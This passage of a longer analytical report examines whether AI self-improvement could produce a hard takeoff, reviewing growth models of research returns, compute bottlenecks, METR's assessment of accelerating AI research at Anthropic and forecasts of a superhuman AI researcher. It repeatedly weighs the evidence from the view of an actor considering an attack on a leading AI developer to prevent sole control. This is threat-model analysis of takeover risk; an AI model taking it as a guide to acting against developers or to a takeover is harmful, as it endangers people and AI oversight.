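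Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson use the returns to software research, or r, which is the number of times AI software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. They count an improvement as a doubling if it raises AI's research output as much as running twice as many copies would. Each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, but the AI workforce doing it is twice as large, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. The loop therefore accelerates if r > 1 and slows if r < 1.

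If the first doubling takes a month and r is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If r is 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows in the second case, but AI still improves about thirtyfold in under a year. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly comparable to recent yearly progress from software and hardware together.

Economists usually put the condition in terms of a growth equation:

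rate of improvement = δR^λA^(1 − β).

Here A is the level of AI technology, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, R grows in proportion to A, so the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). This rate rises as AI improves only if λ > β, which is again the condition r > 1, since r = λ/β.

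Human research should follow the same equation, so r can be estimated now. Over a period of steady growth, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Another estimate is that the cost of running such a model halves every 3.6 months, though that includes the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They settle on a halving time of six months for both training and running.

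Eth and Davidson estimate that r is between 1 and 4. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares this with other estimates, which run from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Of these other estimates, only the one for language models has a range entirely above 1, from 1.07 to 3.21, and the rest have ranges that include 1.

A value above 1 would be more convincing if only research effort had grown, but companies were also buying far more chips in those years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that progress in algorithms has historically depended on this growth in computing power. Some of the progress attributed to additional researchers may therefore have come from additional computing.

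### Can thinking replace experiments?

AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments, which also need chips. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers and no extra chips, nearly all of them might be waiting for results. But a million good researchers might choose which ones to run so carefully that they needed far fewer experiments.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the conditions for an explosion depend on how easily research labour can replace computing. If it can do so easily, an explosion requires only that λ be greater than β, as before. If it can't, β must be below zero, which means ideas would have to get *easier* to find as AI improved. A constant staff of human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

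To find out which is true, they looked at what companies do when prices change. Their data have 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and computing for its research, and estimated

ln(computing per employee) = constant + σ ln(wage / price of computing).

The elasticity of substitution is σ. If σ is above 1, labour and computing can replace each other fairly easily. If it is below 1, they are complements, so a shortage of either holds research back. The estimate was 2.58, which means that when wages double relative to the price of computing, companies use about six times as much computing per employee.

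Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, which replaced the amount of computing with the number of experiments that a company could run at close to the size of its best model. They did this because, as a company's best models get bigger, it may have to run bigger experiments to learn anything useful about them. This time they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

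The two versions give different results because computing got cheaper while frontier experiments got more expensive. If the price of computing halves, wages stay the same, and a company buys six times as much computing per employee, it seems very willing to replace people with chips. But if its best model now takes ten times as much computing to train, one experiment at that scale costs five times as much. Per employee, the company is running 40% fewer of these experiments and spending three times as much on them, so it seems unable to do without them.

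Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is right. The first uses better data, but if it were correct, taking the size of the best models into account shouldn't have changed the answer. The second depends most on data about research computing, and Whitfill and Wu had no figures for that. Based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training in every year. This implies that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed. It also puts training computing on both sides of the second equation, which may help to explain why that equation fits the data so closely.

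Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of research and development computing going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error in this ratio would matter little if the ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did. Whitfill and Wu both co-wrote this later paper, which describes their 2025 findings as inconclusive.

Eth and Davidson answer the compute objection by arguing that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. This reply works only if small experiments are good enough. Whitfill and Wu observe that better algorithms raise the effective size of the best model and of the experiments by the same factor, so researchers who have to test ideas at the frontier can't run more experiments than before. AI might still keep improving AI if it kept getting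 better at predicting large results from small experiments. Researchers could test that by checking how often a method that works on a small model also works on one a thousand times larger, and whether AI predicts this better than people do.

### Tadepalli's task model

Most of these models also assume that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research organisation, objects that this implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, some that AI can do and some that only humans can. The tasks are complements, so doing one brilliantly doesn't make up for neglecting another.

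In this model, AI can improve in capability, which is the share of tasks it can do at all, and in efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing. Tadepalli counts it as a gain in efficiency if an AI that already writes code starts writing better code with the same amount of computing, and as a gain in capability if it starts designing experiments, which it couldn't do before.

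A 1% improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ%. With the same λ and β as before, and with σ now measuring how well one research task can replace another, a software intelligence explosion requires both

efficiency returns = λη/β > 1

and

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1.

Neither the share of research tasks AI can do nor its efficiency at them can make up for the other. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks and becomes almost infinitely efficient at them. The human researchers can all move to the remaining 10%, but if tasks can't replace each other at all, research speeds up at most tenfold. With the degree of substitution that Tadepalli assumes, the limit is about 370-fold. Research can keep accelerating only if AI keeps taking over more of the human tasks.

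Suppose that AI learns to do every task but never becomes more efficient. If the company's chips can do the work of 1,000 researchers, the company will never have more extra labour than that. Progress slows as the research problems get harder. The loop can sustain itself only if AI becomes more efficient, so that the same chips can do the work of more researchers.

### An explosion in 49% of draws

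Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of AI efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. Each year, AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient, and staff at the leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so their ratio is 1.07.

The capability returns are harder to estimate, because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. Tadepalli then removes the part of this progress that came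 from larger training runs and estimates the capability returns at 3.45.

To see how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli drew random values for the six inputs 200,000 times from ranges based on the published evidence.

| | Baseline estimate | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

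Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Efficiency returns alone were too low in 37%, capability returns alone in 7%, and both in another 7%. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of draws, a result Tadepalli considers more reliable than the 49%.

The capability estimate rests on few observations, although it looks comfortably high. Only 15 of the tasks with measured human times took longer than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5. Tadepalli has to assume that the pattern in those 15 tasks also holds for research projects that take months. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and a clear scope, which much real research lacks.

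The efficiency estimate depends on how Tadepalli combines four sources. Half the weight goes to a study of the falling price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. That study alone would give returns of 1.36. Another source, with a sixth of the weight, would give only 0.1, because it attributes nearly all the efficiency gains from 2012 to 2023 to changes that help large models much more than small ones, and Tadepalli uses only the small remainder. Leaving this source out would raise the efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 1.26.

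The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that one researcher chose using data on how companies developed AI in the past, and Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. An actor that put 49% into the threshold formula would make a second mistake, because its world model requires much more than an explosion.

### What to measure first

The simulation is more useful for deciding which inputs to study. Tadepalli calculated how much knowing each input exactly would reduce the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, and knowing the growth of research inputs would remove 11%. No other input would remove more than 2%. Knowing every input except the rate of efficiency progress would remove only 24%.

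In this model, measuring the growth of AI's time horizon more precisely would remove almost none of the uncertainty, even though the time horizon is a popular measure of AI progress. Capability returns already exceed 1 in most draws, so a new record time horizon would rarely change the result.

Efficiency progress is a much better test. A software intelligence explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the fifth with the slowest. If we treat these shares as probabilities, purely for illustration, a result in the fastest fifth has a likelihood ratio of about 6 in favour of an explosion, compared with 2 or less for the Olympiad gold. A result in the slowest fifth would practically rule an explosion out, so the test could do more to reassure an actor than to alarm it.

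Outsiders can't measure this well. The price of reaching a fixed score has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test, but prices also reflect better hardware and companies' commercial decisions. The companies know how much computing each of their models took. Cunningham and colleagues list what they could publish without revealing too much, including the growth of algorithmic efficiency, the shares of research spending that go to staff, data and different uses of computing, and the share of technical advances that come from AI. There are currently no public figures for the amount of computing that companies use to run AI researchers.

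But Tadepalli's ranking covers only the inputs in the model, which leaves out the computing that companies use for training and experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, there may be no explosion however fast efficiency improves. So whether research labour can replace experiments also belongs near the top of the list, even though the simulation doesn't score it.

Some of the omissions could instead make an explosion look too unlikely. In the model, AI never takes over every research task, and an AI with better judgement than any human researcher counts only as more efficient, though some forecasts of an explosion depend on such judgement. Tadepalli also had to combine growth rates from different periods. Staff growth was measured largely since late 2022, while the main efficiency figure covers April 2024 to November 2025.

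Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure AI's abilities with an index that combines many tests, and calculate that the loop sustains itself if one more point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual figure at around 9% since coding agents appeared, based on the speed-ups that engineers report. They find that it has been rising, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their estimate is compatible with Tadepalli's 1.07, because Tadepalli's conditions describe what eventually happens if past rates continue as AI takes over more of the work. An actor with access to a company's data could track whether the figure was approaching 15%.

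Tadepalli's model also suggests a gentler way to prevent an explosion, which is to limit efficiency progress so that the efficiency returns stay at or below 1. This is enough whatever happens to capability. It requires reducing the returns by about 6% from the baseline of 1.07, but by 60% from the top of the interval, which would be far harder to enforce. Even so, an actor that attacked because it expected an explosion would need to explain why it couldn't slow efficiency progress instead. The effect of its attack could also fade, because if software improved a thousandfold, anyone with the new software could do the same research with a thousandth of the chips.

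### Acceleration without a hard takeoff

A loop can meet the returns condition and still take years to transform AI. The condition compares each doubling with the one before it, so it doesn't specify how long the first one takes. The table shows how long a thousandfold improvement, or ten doublings, would take by Eth and Davidson's formula.

| Returns to software research | If the first doubling takes 1 month | If it takes 6 months |
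|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.5 years | 27 years |
| 1 | 10 months | 5 years |
| 1.07 | 8 months | 4 years |
| 3 | 2.7 months | 16 months |

With returns of 1.07, Tadepalli's baseline for efficiency, the takeoff could be hard or gradual. Eth and Davidson estimate that efficiency was doubling every six months when they wrote, and guess that it would double in one month just after AI takes over all software research. The guess depends on how many AI researchers a company can run. They estimate that the chips used to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and perhaps many millions within a few years. But the first AIs able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, so ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people.

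The time each cycle of AI improving AI takes also matters. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the generation time and argues that the usual equations leave it out by treating progress as continuous. If training a new model takes at least a month, there can be at most twelve generations a year. Progress can still outpace any exponential, because each generation may improve on the last by a larger factor, but it can't become infinite at a particular date, which would require the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero.

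Eth and Davidson expect better algorithms to shorten training runs. Ord accepts that this could help for a while but thinks the time between model generations would eventually reach a minimum. A company whose training runs take three months can't double its software every five days by training a new model each time. It would need either improvements that don't require a new training run or much larger jumps from one model to the next. Larger jumps would be more dangerous because people would have fewer intermediate systems to learn from.

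The condition also doesn't specify where the acceleration stops. Ord thinks something would end it before any mathematical infinity, but the limit could be many orders of magnitude above today's systems or quite close to them. Cunningham and colleagues describe how the loop could produce only a growth spurt. If the code that runs calculations on a chip is already 50% efficient, research can at most double its efficiency. Or AI might be good at improving one part of training and bad at improving another. If the two parts cost the same and AI makes the first almost free, the total cost falls by almost half, and further progress then depends on the part AI is bad at improving. An actor that measured the loop during the spurt would find returns above 1 and could easily mistake the spurt for the start of a hard takeoff.

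The acceleration might also be narrow. AI improves fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making code run faster. Cunningham and colleagues show that these skills could sustain the loop while the broader abilities that matter to the economy improved much more slowly, perhaps for lack of data. A company in this position would see its algorithms improving faster every month, but its AI might be little better at running a business or negotiating with a government. To learn whether a hard takeoff was under way, the company would have to test those broader abilities separately.

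## Testing for hard takeoff: measurements inside AI companies

AI companies hold most of the data needed to model AI self-improvement, and until 2026 outsiders saw very little of it. In November of that year, METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR estimated that these models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. This is good evidence that the feedback loop has started, but much weaker evidence that it will lead to a hard takeoff.

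### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) from 12 August to 29 October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

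METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the *Epoch Capabilities Index* from the research group Epoch AI. The index combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with the rate before then. METR's results, shown in the table, come from Lorica and from EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

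| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement about well-specified tasks | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The wider range shows how much the estimate varies with the choice of method, whereas the confidence interval covers random error within one method. If the true value were 1.1, the bottom of the wider range, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain.

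The 1.4 figure matters because METR warned that Anthropic's comparatively slow growth in earlier years could have inflated the main estimate. Suppose one company used to gain 10 points a year on an index while its best competitor gained 15, and now both gain 18. The first company has accelerated 1.8-fold and the second only 1.2-fold, but part of the first company's acceleration may be a one-time effect of catching up.

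Another possibility is that progress jumped once and then continued at a more ordinary pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could fit this explanation, with the jump coming at Mythos, a new family of Claude models, but he thinks the unreleased models rule it out. Including them raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

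*dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, redraws METR's chart to test whether a jump and an acceleration together could explain the data. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. If the new slope starts ten weeks later, to give researchers time to make use of Mythos, it is 1.69 times the old one. These are informal fits to a few points, but they show that it is hard to tell from the chart whether there was a twofold acceleration or a smaller one plus a jump.

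METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but said it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Hiring may have been one of them, since dprkay counts two researchers, out of eleven quoted, who mentioned it. METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, because compute had not been growing faster than before. It also found that AI systems had not yet carried out any major, high-impact part of model training on their own, so the acceleration came from people working with AI.

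### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public but had to let METR disclose that there were redactions. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers go faster.

Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence is stronger than the published evidence, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Readers know what METR concluded but can't check how the conclusion would change under other assumptions. For example, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the following year. Someone who believes a shortage of computing for experiments will slow research would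 want to see how METR decided this, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

An earlier episode shows how much can depend on what a company chooses to publish. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a large speed-up from AI that had not yet reached twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

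A factor of 2 mattered because Anthropic had made it a warning threshold. Its safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with automation as a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic later wrote in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

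Setting the threshold in advance was sensible, but it didn't settle how much evidence would count as crossing it. With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, Anthropic could honestly have said either that it had crossed the threshold or that it hadn't. An actor that planned to attack when a measurement reached a particular value would have the same problem, and would also have to rely on a judgment without necessarily being allowed to see the evidence for it.

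### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic estimated Claude led about a quarter of this research in August 2026. The figure was below 1% in February.

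*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its model development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its lowest level. Claude then investigated how the company performs each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. AI "leads" a task if it can do most of it from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, but over 90% of it was at least collaborative.

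Claude's 26% share of the work doesn't determine how much faster research goes. If Claude did that 26% instantly and people did the other 74% as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. It could go much faster if Claude also helped with the rest, or barely faster if people spent the time they saved on checking Claude's work. Both the investigator and the rater were Claude, so they might share a mistaken idea of what leading a project involves. The growth since February is harder to dismiss, because a constant bias would have inflated both figures.

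OpenAI has reported similar changes. In the September instalment of *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. But OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind these measures, because research has many other potential bottlenecks, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

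### Cotra's tenfold speed-up

If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, its researchers must be working more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster they are working. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her calculation has three steps.

The first step is to separate the contribution of better algorithms from that of more training compute, since AI models improve through both. METR found that growth in training compute had not sped up, so better algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. Suppose compute and algorithms each used to supply half of the progress. If total progress doubles while compute's contribution stays the same, the contribution of algorithms must rise from 0.5 to 1.5 times the old total, so they must improve three times as fast.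 If compute used to supply only a third, algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for further uncertainty.

The second step separates researchers from experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computing are about equally important, in the form

research output = √(labour × experimental computing).

If computing continues on its previous trend, doubling output requires four times the labour, and tripling it requires nine times.

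The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and Anthropic can't hire people fast enough to compensate, so AI has to help more and more to keep progress at its new speed. Cotra guesses that after several months of this, AI would need to speed up labour about tenfold. She compares this to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside, which would be much more useful than giving each of them nine extra colleagues.

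The calculation magnifies any error in the measurement it starts from. The next table repeats the first two steps for different accelerations, assuming that compute and algorithms previously contributed equally.

| Acceleration due to AI | Algorithms must improve faster by a factor of | Research labour must speed up by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest result from different analysis choices) | 1.2 | 1.4 |
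| 1.4 (other developers included) | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.7 (about 80% of the main estimate's acceleration) | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 2.8 (top of the confidence interval) | 4.6 | 21 |

Someone who accepts all of Cotra's assumptions could therefore infer anything from a modest improvement to a twentyfold speed-up, before accounting for new ideas becoming harder to find.

One way to check her answer is to measure researchers' productivity directly, as Thomas Kwa of METR tried to do in July. He started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with anything else. In the simplest model, their total output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. This estimate barely changes if code and other work are harder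 or easier to substitute for each other than in this model.

Kwa's central estimate is lower, about 2.5, because AI probably helps less with the most important code. AI-written code may also be longer than necessary, or do things that nobody would previously have thought worth programming. Kwa roughly estimates from an earlier experiment that AI code is 1.83 times as long for the same function, which would reduce the speed-up to about 2.

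Under Cotra's assumptions, researchers who worked 2.5 times as fast would make overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast, which is the low end of the range METR would find unsurprising. The two estimates may still be compatible, because Kwa's data come from the second quarter of 2026, and AI improved between then and October and probably helps with more than code. But if later productivity measurements stay near 2.5, either AI has caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks or Cotra's model is wrong.

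### Can researchers tell how much AI helps them?

Cotra notes that her tenfold estimate is close to informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put the speed-up at about twelvefold. Those reports came from Slack polls, and METR gave them little weight because the respondents hadn't thought about the question for long.

It is also hard to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. In a METR experiment from early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but METR has not been able to repeat the experiment reliably. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) explains that more and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The developers who benefited most were probably the most likely to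 refuse, so the new data would understate how much AI helps.

Survey answers also depend on whether the question is about speed or value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. When Anthropic relied on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, METR (2026) judged that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Staff reports are therefore weak evidence for a tenfold speed-up, though they suggest that the true figure is well above 1.

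### Will the acceleration compound?

Cotra's larger worry is that the speed-up will compound. If AI now lets researchers do a year's work in about a month, they will build better AI sooner, which will speed them up even more. She writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

A single measurement showing that AI is improving at twice its old pace is compatible with both a steady pace and a compounding one, but the two lead to very different timelines. An "old year" of progress is the amount that AI used to improve in a year. If the pace stays at twice the old one, ten old years of progress take five years. If it starts there but doubles again after each old year of progress, the first takes six months, the second three months and the third six weeks, and all ten fit within a year.

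Forecasters have nevertheless changed their minds a great deal. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, estimates from METR's figures that AI is causing a 1.7-fold acceleration. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of its forecasting model had put the chance of reaching that pace by November below 4%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose its AIs alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI.

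Some of these forecasts don't depend on compounding. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, while extending the trend in staff members' reports gives mid-2028. Another method keeps only the old model's simulations that match METR's estimate, and gives a median of February 2027. That date deserves less trust because it comes from a few runs of a model that had just made a bad prediction. Lifland and colleagues look for the reason the prediction failed but reach no strong conclusion. The forecast moves later when they also require the simulations to match an acceleration of only 1.2 in May.

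### Sooner is not the same as faster

An AI that can do all AI research may arrive in 2027 without causing a software intelligence explosion. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who helped derive the conditions for such an explosion, treats METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. He divides the feedback loop into three stages.

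In the first stage, more capable AI provides more research labour. Davidson thinks this stage is much stronger than he used to believe. Anthropic's index rose by about as much as it used to in two years, and useful research labour apparently rose far more than he would have expected from that.

In the second stage, extra labour increases the total research effort, which also depends on computing. The doubling at Anthropic is evidence against the extreme view that more labour barely helps unless computing grows faster too, because growth in training compute didn't speed up. But Davidson finds more moderate views plausible, in which a shortage of computing stops the acceleration only at several times today's pace. Anthropic hasn't reached that pace, so its data can't test these views. Davidson also worries that many new algorithms might work only on larger models, in which case a company with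 a fixed supply of chips would stop discovering them. He therefore thinks the case for this stage is only slightly stronger than before.

In the third stage, research effort produces more capable AI. Some of the faster progress in late 2025 probably had causes other than AI, so progress may have been easier than people thought. Davidson makes a small update on this stage too.

If AI caused very little of the acceleration and the other inputs grew as usual, then the same research effort must have produced more progress, which makes the third stage stronger. A sceptic could avoid both updates only by showing that hiring or computing for experiments had also sped up. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle whether they did, because a company can expand its experiments without training its main models on more chips.

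Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but "could still go either way". His distinction matters for an actor considering an attack. An early takeoff would leave less time for talks and tests, but evidence that it will come early doesn't show that it will be hard, as premise 2 requires.

### Tasks with clear answers

Automating AI research also might not produce a general superintelligence, because it may speed up progress only in skills whose results are easy to check. AECI tracks only easily checked tasks, so it can't rule this out.

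Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that AI's research abilities are becoming harder to measure. Their update adds tasks that are much longer and more open-ended than those in METR's older tests. AI continued to improve exponentially on tasks that a computer can score. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

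Designing an evaluation is part of AI research, so this suggests that people still have to provide some of the judgement, though that may change soon. Companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which works well in coding and mathematics but badly where success is vague or takes months to confirm. If companies found a good way to reward judgement, progress on open-ended work could quickly catch up with progress in coding and mathematics.

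AI looks even less capable in data from ordinary work than in METR's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam (2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of time horizons with estimates from OpenAI's and Google's records of how their staff use AI. These time horizons are for an 80% success rate instead of 50%. For the same models, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. One extrapolation for the best models of September 2026 gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's estimate, so OpenAI's estimate must be about 12 minutes.

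This can be true even though The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. An agent capable of long work may still be unreliable, often finishing a three-hour task but failing one in five twelve-minute tasks. Such an agent is useful to a researcher who can check its results, but much less useful to a company that wants to do the work without human involvement.

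Naam's comparison has limits. He considers the objections that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies and that some of the tasks people delegate may be impossible. Impossible tasks would make even a perfect AI look worse. Still, someone who hears that an AI can do a day's work should ask whether that means in a test or in an office, and how often it succeeds.

### What a twofold speed-up rules out

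METR's finding counts most strongly against the view that AI does little for AI research. It also counts against forecasts of a very gentle acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The finding is also evidence against the extreme version of the computing bottleneck argument, as Davidson argues.

A measurable twofold acceleration of research while life goes on as normal doesn't distinguish well between a hard takeoff and a gradual one. Christiano, who expects a gradual takeoff, has long predicted that AI would speed up research a little, then double its pace, and only later transform the world. Many people who believe in a software intelligence explosion would also expect such an acceleration shortly before one. The finding fits worst with Yudkowsky's suggestion that an AI that is mediocre at improving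 itself might appear only a month, or an hour, before one that is great at it, because AI appears to have been doing useful but limited work on its own improvement for months already. A sudden jump could still come later from a method that nobody has discovered yet.

Suppose an actor thinks there was an 80% chance of seeing a result like METR's by now if takeoff will be hard, and a 50% chance if it won't. These illustrative numbers give a likelihood ratio of 1.6, which would raise a 20% credence in hard takeoff to about 29%. The increase should be smaller if the actor doubts the measurement. Its credence in the whole world model should rise even less, because a twofold speed-up at one company isn't evidence about whether that company would end up in sole control.

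### Which measurements would settle it

The remaining hypotheses make different predictions about what would happen if the computing available for research stopped growing.

| Hypothesis | Pace on tasks with clear answers | Pace on open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The acceleration was a one-off jump | Falls back towards the old pace | Falls back too |
| Computing will become a bottleneck | Rises for a while, then levels off | Levels off, perhaps sooner |
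| AI is improving only at checkable work | Keeps rising | Rises slowly or not at all |
| A broad software intelligence explosion has begun | Keeps rising, with each gain arriving sooner | Keeps rising as well |

Nobody has observed these conditions, because computing power has not stopped growing. METR found that training compute wasn't growing faster than before, but it was still growing, and Kwa puts the growth at about threefold a year. On the assumptions he takes from Greenblatt, that growth alone multiplies total research effort by about 1.6 each year. If Anthropic's pace rose from two to three times the old pace by late 2027, more chips might explain much of the change.

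A company could get closer to a real test by giving one research group a fixed amount of computing power for a year and each new AI model as it appeared. If the group's discoveries kept arriving faster, a shortage of experiments would clearly not be holding it back yet. If its progress sped up for three months and then stopped accelerating, that shortage would look like a much more serious limit. The group would have to work on problems whose solutions also help the largest models, or the test would show only that small experiments need little computing power.

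The capability index may be too imprecise to detect a change in time. This year's estimate is 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If next year's estimate were 3 with the same proportional uncertainty, its interval would run from about 2.4 to 4.4. The two intervals would overlap, so a year of further acceleration might be indistinguishable from no change.

More frequent readings might not help. On METR's chart, the recent trend is about 29 points a year, or 2.4 a month. dprkay infers that two pairs of entries on the chart are versions of the same underlying model. The scores within each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress, so a monthly reading could depend heavily on which version a company tested. OpenAI's November instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026) includes a version of the index for OpenAI's own models, and a change that appeared at both companies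 in the same quarter would be less likely to be noise. But a takeoff that lasted only a few months could be nearly over before anyone had enough readings to be sure.

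## Testing whether the leader would gain sole control

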